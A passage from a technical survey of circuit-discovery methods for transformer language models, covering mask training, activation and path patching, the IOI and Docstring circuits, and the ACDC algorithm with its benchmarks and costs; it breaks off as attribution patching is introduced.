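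A mask also shows where the surviving weights are. For this analysis, Cao and colleagues raised λ as far as they could while staying within 10 per cent of fine-tuning accuracy, then counted the attention weights left in each layer. The weights for part-of-speech tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for parsing higher up, and those for named entities (names of people, places and organisations) higher still. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a separate classifier on each layer. In the networks with a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across layers, so the order comes from pretraining, not from the search procedure.

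### What a mask can create

A network can still learn when its weights are frozen, because choosing which weights to delete is itself a powerful form of training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports 80 per cent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from an untrained network with a well-chosen mask, where guessing would give 10 per cent. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a large image network with random weights contained a subnetwork, found by search, that classified images as well as a normally trained ResNet-34, a standard network.

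A mask with a separate gate for each of millions of weights has much more room to do this than one with 144 gates for 144 heads, so random networks are an essential control for fine-grained masks. *Break It Down* (2023) repeats the mask training on randomly initialised models. If the results were the same, the subnetworks would not be evidence of what the original model had learned.

Gates with values between 0 and 1 can also rescale weights, which changes the function the network computes. For this reason, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, allowed only 0 or 1 and accepted the drawbacks of the straight-through estimator. They trained a network to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, then froze it and learned a mask over its weights for the first sum alone. Next they inverted the mask, deleting the weights it had kept. In a simple feedforward network,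 accuracy on the first sum fell from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second was still 94 per cent, so the network had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. Keeping only the selected weights is a test like denoising, and deleting them is a test like noising.

The examples used to train a mask also determine what it keeps. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then learned a mask on data where "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and the remaining network did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. They take this as evidence that the network had stored particular combinations instead of a general rule. A circuit found on a narrow set of prompts may likewise omit parts that the model needs for close variants of the task.

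### Doing the task or matching the model

Cao and colleagues trained their masks to get the right answers. A subnetwork that does so may behave quite differently from the full model, and may even outperform it. For example, Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In its training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". The full model was right 47.0 per cent of the time on sentences where such a phrase modified the indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". They then trained a mask on sentences of this kind, and the resulting subnetwork scored 91.4 per cent on others it had not seen.

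The subnetwork shows that the model contains weights that can handle these sentences once the right parts of the model are deleted. It does not explain the full model's behaviour, since the full model fails on about half of the sentences, so it would not count as a faithful circuit.

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had already used an objective that avoids this problem. Their method, DiffMask, uses hard concrete gates to hide as many input words or internal states as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original, whether or not the original was correct. It replaces what it hides with a learned vector instead of zeros, because zeros may themselves carry information. Optimal ablation later applied a similar idea to the parts of a circuit.

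De Cao and colleagues also describe a problem they call hindsight bias, which remains even when the output matches. Suppose a model has to say whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient input may keep a single 8 and delete everything else, since the answer is still yes. But the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s to answer correctly for the full list, so the search would have deleted inputs that the model used.

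DiffMask reduces this bias by training a small network across a whole dataset to choose the mask from the model's hidden states. It can hide a word only if the model's activations up to that layer indicate that the word is unnecessary. In a test with digit lists, where De Cao and colleagues could work out the correct attribution to hidden states, DiffMask matched it almost exactly (a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for exhaustive search). Most later circuit-masking methods instead fit one fixed set of gates per task. These gates have to work on many prompts at once, which rules out the most extreme deletions, but they can still drop a part that the full model uses if the remaining parts can do the task without it.

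Learned gates remain in use. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) applies them to whole blocks, heads and single neurons at once, and closing a block also closes everything inside it. A part stays in the circuit if its gate has a more than one-half probability of being open, which happens when log α is above β ln(−γ/ζ). *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) returns to gates on heads, this time with all weights frozen. It removes heads that a task does not need in order to reduce the model's verbatim recall of its training text.

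*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than gradient-based attribution at every level of task loss. Part of that advantage may come from fitting, since the masks are trained to minimise the task loss used in the comparison, and the method also rescales and shifts the final logits after masking.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing as a baseline for ACDC. They dropped the task head and blended in corrupted activations instead of zeros. They kept the gates on nodes, and later methods moved them to the edges.

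## Finding circuits by hand with causal interventions

Pruning and mask training look for a small network that can do a task. Between 2020 and early 2023, several groups of researchers instead looked for the parts that an intact model uses for one narrow behaviour, such as choosing a pronoun. They changed activations inside the model and measured the effect on its output. At first they tested one part at a time, but by late 2022 they could trace a whole circuit.

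### Testing one part at a time

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators between the prompt and the prediction.

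After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined three effects of this change:

- The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- The indirect effect through a part is the change that results from keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving that part the activation it has for "man".
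- The direct effect is the change that results from putting "man" in the prompt but holding the part at its value for "nurse".

Measuring the indirect effect is a form of activation patching. The experiment on attention heads used sentences about two people and replaced the heads' attention weights. Replacing the weights of ten heads in GPT-2 Small had as large an effect as replacing those of all 144. The other 134 heads may still have had an effect, because many heads reduced the total, and ten well-chosen heads can match the full set by leaving those out.

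An interchange intervention also copies an activation from one run into another, but the researcher first writes down an algorithm and uses it to predict the exact output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher suspects that it adds the first two and stores their sum at some location. She runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If she is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

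*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used this test on a BERT model that judged logical relations between sentences. It compared the model with a known algorithm for the task, and the algorithm's predictions held on subsets of the examples. Probes detected one intermediate result, the relation between two object phrases, at nearly every location, but interventions showed that the model used it at only a few. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extended the method to quantities spread over several parts of a network. The method still requires someone to propose an algorithm first.

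Causal tracing requires no such proposal. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave the model prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which made "Seattle" less likely. Then they restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

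To test the route by which these states affected the output, as well as their location, Meng and colleagues restored them again while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they had been acting through the MLPs.

### Why the replacement should come from a real prompt

Replacing an activation with zeros or noise can give later parts of a model values that no real text would produce. Replacing it with an activation from a similar real prompt is less likely to do this.

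Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, compared the approaches on prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. They were looking for the heads that use the value of the first number. Noise made heads 5.6 (layer 5, head 6) and 6.1 (layer 6, head 1) look important, but it also lowered the probability that the continuation was a number at all, from 88.1 per cent to 82.5 for head 5.6 and 83.9 for head 6.1. When they instead took each head's activation from a prompt with a different number, that probability stayed at about 88 per cent.

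These two heads probably help the model recognise that a number is present, whatever its value, so they don't belong in a circuit for comparing values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true mechanism, so they can't prove that their list of heads is the more accurate one.

### From parts to connections

A list of important heads doesn't show how the heads work together. Elhage and colleagues made connections a natural unit of analysis by multiplying out the equations of small transformers without MLPs. In a one-layer model, the logits are a sum of one term for each path from the input to the output. One path runs directly from the embedding to the logits, so it can reflect only which tokens tend to follow the current one. Each of the other paths runs through one head.

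With two layers, some paths run through a head in each layer, which makes a new behaviour possible. Suppose a text contains the name "Nathan", which GPT-2 splits into "N" and "athan", and later another "N". A previous-token head in the first layer marks the position of "athan" as preceded by "N". At the second "N", an induction head in the second layer attends to the marked position and copies the token there, "athan". The mechanism depends on the connection from the previous-token head's output to the induction head's key.

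Path patching tests one such connection. Wang and colleagues introduced it with the IOI circuit, and for a sending head and a receiving part it works as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the clean prompt again with only the receiver's input replaced by the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the output.

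Freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs, so a connection they call "direct" may pass through MLPs.

A three-node graph illustrates this separation. Node A sends its output to B and C. B multiplies its input by 3, and C adds the outputs of A and B. On the clean prompt, A outputs 2, so B outputs 6 and C outputs 8. On the corrupted prompt, A outputs 0.

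- Patching A everywhere gives C = 0 + 0 = 0, a total effect of 8.
- Patching only the connection from A to C gives C = 0 + 6 = 6, a direct effect of 2.
- Patching only the connection from A to B gives C = 2 + 0 = 2, an indirect effect of 6.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because C is a sum. If C multiplied its inputs, it would output 12 on the clean prompt and 0 after any of the three patches. Each effect would be 12, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to twice the total. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly added up to the total in their experiments, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

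Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. Their method copies each node so that every path has its own version of the input, then gives the clean prompt to the paths in the hypothesis and another prompt to the rest. On the induction heads of a two-layer model, the simple account above explained only 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss. They raised this to 73.5 per cent by adding paths, including some that let the heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. One head also raised the probability of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, even without a matching context.

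### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. They patched the connection from each head to the logits at the last word and found a few heads with large effects. Next they looked for heads that influenced the queries of those heads, then for heads that influenced the new ones, and so on back to the early layers. At each stage they studied what the heads attended to and ran further experiments to identify their roles. The result was 26 heads of seven types. In order of computation, with the backup heads last, they do the following in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

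| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is the subject) |
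| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads signal both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. The model therefore relies mostly on the position signal to suppress "John".

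The two negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that, by making the model less confident, these heads limit its loss when it is wrong. Removing them raises the circuit's logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, may have caused this backup behaviour, but they did not test the idea.

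### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The 26-head circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, but this faithfulness is weak evidence by itself. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful but omits half of what the model uses.

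Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or all the heads of one type, while the 13-head circuit did much worse than the full model. They then searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between circuit and model, adding one head at a time. For the 26-head circuit, some of these sets produced gaps of up to 3.09 in logit difference, nearly as large as the full model's score, and the 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps. The sets mixed heads of several types, so it was hard to tell from them what was missing.

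The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. A head passes if there is some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing that head too changes the logit difference. Every head passed, but some barely did. For example, with the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. The share was 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned the already repeated name instead. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

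### Greater-Than and Docstring

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where GPT-2 Small should predict a number above 32. Their corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701. Seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to favour later years. The model's score is the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The circuit kept 89.5 per cent of the full model's score when everything else received the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the circuit instead lowered the score from 81.7 to −36.6 per cent. The model also uses this circuit when it shouldn't. If the war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts a later year.

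The Docstring circuit is in a four-layer model without MLPs, trained on English and Python code. The description inside a Python function, called a docstring, often lists the function's arguments in order, and the model has to predict the next one. Early heads match the argument just listed to the same name in the function's definition, and two heads in the last layer copy the name that comes after it in the definition. One head does two jobs at different positions in the prompt. Eight heads chose the right name 42 per cent of the time when the outputs of all other heads were taken from another prompt. The full model chose it 56 per cent of the time, and chance was 17 per cent. Adding three more heads to the eight raised their accuracy to 58 per cent.

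### What automated methods could use

The search for the IOI circuit repeated the same patching step at every stage, which a program can do, although people still had to interpret the heads. According to *The Same But Different* (2024), path patching became the field's most standard technique. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a crude form of automation on their number prompts by adding heads in order of their individual effects. With all MLPs left intact, two heads explained 72.8 per cent of the behaviour and eight explained 98.0 per cent.

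Researchers could also compare an algorithm's output with the finished circuits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI partly for this reason. But published circuits are a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system can evidently get much of a circuit right by recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of IOI heads and cites earlier reports of them, but credits the wrong laboratory.

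The people who traced these circuits also doubted that the circuits were complete. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place and described only attention heads, yet ablating all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The Docstring researchers listed leads they did not follow. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that path patching tests whether a set of paths is sufficient. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical parts, any majority of them passes the test, even with the rest left out. So when an algorithm returns a head that isn't in the published circuit, the head may be a false positive or a part that the original researchers missed.

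## How ACDC removes edges one at a time

Researchers who traced circuits by hand spent much of their time corrupting one connection after another, measuring the output, and keeping each connection that changed it. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues turned this process into an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Their workflow has three steps: choosing a behaviour and a measure, choosing the units, and patching. ACDC automates only the last, so a researcher still has to do the first two, write the corrupted prompts, and work out what the remaining parts do.

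### The algorithm

ACDC begins with the full computational graph and a threshold τ. It visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one by one:

1. Run the model on the clean prompts, but give this edge, and every edge deleted so far, its value from the corrupted prompts.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and this output.
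3. If the divergence is less than τ above its value before the test, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

With G for the full model and H for the current circuit, ACDC deletes an edge e when

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

An imaginary model with two parts, A and B, and five edges shows how this works. The input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the parts compute

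A = input

B = 3 × A + 0.1 × input

output = B + 0.1 × A

The output is the logit difference between the only two possible answers. On the clean prompt it is 3.2, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.96. With τ = 0.01, the run goes as follows:

| Edge tested | Output without it | KL divergence | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.483 | Keep |
| A → output | 3.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Delete |
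| A → B | 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.483 | Keep |
| input → B | 3.0 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | Delete |
| input → A | 0 | 0.528 | 0.527 | Keep |

The circuit is the chain from the input through A and B to the output. Because ACDC works backwards, it tests the edges leaving a node before the edges entering it. If it has deleted all the edges leaving a node, corrupting the edges entering it can't affect the output, so ACDC deletes those too.

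The threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia-410m, a language model whose graph has 80,581 edges, with a threshold of about 0.00025. The resulting circuit kept 4.3 per cent of the edges and had a KL divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold, because the small changes from about 77,000 deletions added up.

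### When either of two inputs is enough

Suppose a component of the model computes max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. This is an OR gate, since either input is enough to make the output 1. If ACDC first replaces a with its corrupted value, the output is still max(0, 1) = 1, so it deletes a. When it then does the same to b, the output falls to max(0, 0) = 0, so it keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a and deleted b. Either circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete. With an AND gate such as min(a, b), ACDC keeps both inputs.

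Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer in which two heads output a = 1 and b = 1, and an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. ACDC found one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing also found only one, along with several irrelevant nodes. The head importance score found neither, because ReLU's input is −1, so slightly changing a or b leaves its output at 0 and both gradients are zero.

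The order of testing also affects real circuits. By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Conmy and colleagues reversed the order of heads for one task because it gave better results, although a head's number has no meaning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the order of heads within each layer and ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI at one threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

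One remedy is to test in both directions. If the model runs on the corrupted prompt and only a gets its clean value, the output changes to max(1, 0) = 1, so a counts as important. The same holds for b. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added this denoising test to ACDC's usual noising test. Deleting the resulting circuits from GPT-2 Small did more damage than deleting ordinary ACDC circuits of the same size, which suggests that the new circuits included more of the redundant parts. Faithfulness hardly changed, as expected, since a faithful circuit needs only one input to an OR gate. In the IOI circuit, the edges entering an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role.

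### Scoring an algorithm against known circuits

To find out whether ACDC returns the right edges, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits from earlier studies as answer keys. Two rates describe how well a returned circuit matches the key:

- The true-positive rate is the share of the key's edges that the algorithm returned.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it returned.

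Raising the threshold removes more edges and lowers both rates. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for many thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for an algorithm that can recover the whole key with no false positives, and normally 0.5 for random guessing. Conmy and colleagues' AUCs can fall well below 0.5 because they made a pessimistic assumption between measured points, holding the true-positive rate at its lower value until the next point.

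When circuits are small, the AUC overstates how well an algorithm recovers them. Their key for IOI has 1,041 edges, and about 32,000 other edges are possible. If an algorithm returned 1,000 edges and 300 were wrong, its false-positive rate would still be under 1 per cent. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), for example, ACDC and a method based on graph learning had similar AUCs, but ACDC recovered more of the correct edges when neither could return a circuit larger than the key.

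For comparison, Conmy and colleagues ran the two pruning methods using corrupted activations instead of zeros. They trained the subnetwork-probing mask to keep the KL divergence low instead of to predict labels, then rounded every value to 0 or 1. They varied the sparsity penalty λ from 0.01 to 250 to get circuits of different sizes. For the head importance score, they kept the normalisation by layer and selected the k highest-scoring parts for every possible k.

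Both baselines select nodes, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. This puts the baselines at a disadvantage, since they can't drop an unused edge between two useful nodes. But ACDC also did better than the baselines at recovering the right nodes. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, its node AUCs were 0.950 on Docstring, 0.890 on Greater-Than and 0.880 on IOI, compared with 0.928, 0.827 and 0.842 for subnetwork probing.

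### The ranking depends on the setting

The edge AUCs below come from three settings: the one Conmy and colleagues recommend, one that uses each task's own measure instead of KL divergence, and one that uses zeros instead of corrupted activations.

| Setting | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, corrupted activations | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
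| | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Task measure, corrupted activations | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL, zero ablation | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

ACDC leads on all three tasks in the recommended setting. On IOI, however, it comes last with the task measure, and it falls well behind the head importance score with zero ablation. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovers both circuits perfectly with zero ablation but scores only 0.679 and 0.200 with corrupted activations. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to check the results against, and so can't tell which setting works.

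Part of the drop on IOI comes from the negative name movers, the heads that lower the correct name's logit. When ACDC uses logit difference, it deletes an edge unless the deletion lowers the difference by at least τ. Deleting a negative head raises the difference, so ACDC discards these heads at every threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC can find them, but only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC returned 443 edges, including some from both negative heads, but it also included several heads that are not in the published circuit.

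Conmy and colleagues tried two other rules. One keeps the circuit's score close to the full model's instead of as high as possible. This was unstable, because whether a head seems useful depends on whether the current circuit is above or below the target. In one run of an early version, the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, while they give 3.55 for the IOI circuit. The other rule deletes an edge only if the score changes little in either direction, and on IOI it did worse than plain logit difference.

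ACDC's best-known result comes from a setting in which it did poorly overall. On Greater-Than, using the task's own measure and a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC returned 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges, so the run recovered only 26 per cent of it. Such a run guarantees only that the AUC is at least 0.26, so this impressive result is compatible with the overall AUC of 0.461.

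An IOI run with KL divergence and a higher threshold was similarly precise, returning nine heads that are all among the 26 in the published circuit. However, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that the sparsest ACDC circuits for IOI did worse than choosing at random between the two names.

*Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes for the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, calls ACDC's results relatively poor. Atkinson attributes ACDC's influence less to the algorithm than to the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and that known circuits can be used to test the automation. The notes give average AUCs across all tasks of 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing, without naming a setting. In the final version of the ACDC paper, the averages over five tasks with corrupted activations are 0.580 for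 ACDC and 0.636 for subnetwork probing with the task measures, and 0.717 for ACDC and 0.657 for subnetwork probing with KL divergence wherever it applies. The notes' ranking therefore fits the task-measure setting, though the numbers don't match exactly. The notes also describe ACDC as weak on Docstring, but the final version reports 0.97 or higher in both settings, so the notes may draw on an earlier version.

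The framing has proved more durable than any particular ranking of the algorithms. The table shows that the choice of measure and ablation can matter more than the choice of algorithm, and researchers could learn this only because Conmy and colleagues had set up a common test.

### Problems with the answer keys

The answer keys are also unreliable. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues built the key by connecting every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds, and by including all connections between these heads and the MLPs. Nobody had tested each of the 1,041 edges separately. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections that the original researchers had included, because these would have made up more than half the key.

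The Docstring researchers had proposed specific edges but lacked the software to test them. Conmy and colleagues ran that test and compared the result with ACDC's circuits:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Answer key | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Original eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
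| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The reference circuit used to score ACDC fails at the task. Its logit difference is negative, so on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC's AUC of 0.982 therefore measures agreement with a failing circuit, and the 34-edge circuit that most resembles the reference also fails. The 98-edge and 258-edge circuits match the model much better, but their extra edges are treated as errors in the AUC.

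Some of ACDC's disagreements with the key counted in its favour. It left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which the Docstring researchers had included but which turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports that a different method omitted the same two heads. ACDC also found head 1.0, which the Docstring researchers had added to their original eight-head circuit to improve performance. But it could not show that head 1.4 does different jobs at different positions, because Conmy and colleagues had merged the token positions to save time.

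### A test on networks that can't do the task

Conmy and colleagues also used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. They took a two-layer model with 305 edges that does induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and shuffled the query, key and value weights within each layer. The resulting reset network has activations of about the same size but can no longer do the task. They then searched this network for a circuit that reproduces the original model's output. If an algorithm finds one, it has created the behaviour by choosing which edges to remove, and could do the same in an ordinary network.

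All three methods found much better circuits in the trained network than in the reset one, so they all detect something the model has learned. With zero ablation, however, subnetwork probing and the head importance score also improved performance on the reset network. Subnetwork probing did so to a lesser extent with corrupted activations. Its improvement fits the earlier finding that a mask over random weights can perform a task. ACDC was less prone to improving the reset network, perhaps because it makes a single pass of yes-or-no decisions and has no continuous values to tune.

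ACDC has also helped researchers study a behaviour that had no published circuit. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 Small predicts "he". Mathwin and colleagues investigated this by running ACDC on a graph with separate nodes for the important token positions. In the resulting circuit, the node with the most incoming edges was the layer 7 MLP at the word "is", which carries no information about gender by itself. They then used path patching to confirm that information about the name passes through this position.

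### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC needs about one forward pass for each edge, over the whole set of prompts. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts in the model. Pythia-410m has 2.6 times as many heads and MLPs as Pythia-160m but 7 times as many edges (80,581 versus 11,467), and each pass through it also takes longer. ACDC must test the edges in sequence, because each result depends on which edges it has already deleted.

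Conmy and colleagues finished an IOI run in 8 minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU by using 50 prompts and treating each head as a single node. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about 5 hours on one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, also on an A100, while gradient methods took under 10 seconds. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC. They accepted the long running time because, in the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15 per cent.

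ACDC can save time by testing fewer edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, first removed edges with low gradient scores and then ran ACDC on the rest. On Docstring, the combination matched the answer key better than the gradient scores alone.

Another way is to make each pass faster. Models usually store numbers with 16 or 32 bits, and using 8 saves memory and time. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *PAHQ* that converting everything to 8 bits lowered ACDC's AUC on IOI from 0.98 to 0.53. ACDC depends on small differences, which coarse rounding erases. In the 8-bit format they used, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If an edge adds 0.4 to a value of 8 in the residual stream, the sum rounds back to 8, and the edge appears to have no effect.

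Their method uses 32 bits for the head whose outgoing edge ACDC is testing, 8 bits for the other heads, and 16 bits for the rest of the model. Since the order of tests is known in advance, the program can load the next head's full-precision weights while it computes with the low-precision ones. For GPT-2 on IOI, the method cut the running time from 99 minutes to under 21 and memory use from 6.23 to 4.24 gigabytes. The AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.96 on IOI and from 0.95 to 0.89 on Docstring.

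Most of the speed-up came from overlapping loading with computing. Without that overlap, the run still took 94 minutes. The method also doesn't reduce the number of passes, so a fivefold speed-up only makes up for a model with about 2.2 times as many parts, even if each pass on the larger model took no longer.

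## How attribution patching scores every edge with gradients

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge, which makes it impractical for very large models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. Chinchilla has about 39.7 million edges, by the same count that gives GPT-2 Small 32,491. If each pass took one second, testing every edge once would take 459 days.

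Lieberum and colleagues could not use a smaller model to study how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters were right 25 and 26 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among four letters, compared with 68 per cent for the full model.

To save passes, Lieberum and colleagues used the fact that the logits are a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLPs, apart from a final rescaling. One pass on a prompt therefore gives the direct effect of every part. They found 45 parts that accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect, and patched only those, one at a time. But a direct effect leaves out any effect a part has through later parts. Head 24.18, for example, had a large total effect, mostly because it supplied information to other heads. They called the manual work "very labor intensive"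 and asked for more automation.

### Estimating a patch from a slope

Attribution patching estimates the total effect, direct and indirect, of every part at once. Nanda introduced it in a blog post, *Attribution Patching* (2023). He did the original work at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after his colleague Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations, and finished the write-up after leaving. This may be why Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, date the method to 2022, while Conmy and colleagues date the post to 2023. Nanda mentions ACDC as a new project he doesn't know in detail, so the post probably came out before the ACDC paper, which cites it.

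Let e be the vector that an edge carries from one part to another, and let L be the output measure, such as the logit difference. Exact patching replaces the clean vector with the corrupted one and measures

L(e_corrupted) − L(e_clean)

This takes a new forward pass for each edge. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces L with a straight line that has the same slope at the clean value:

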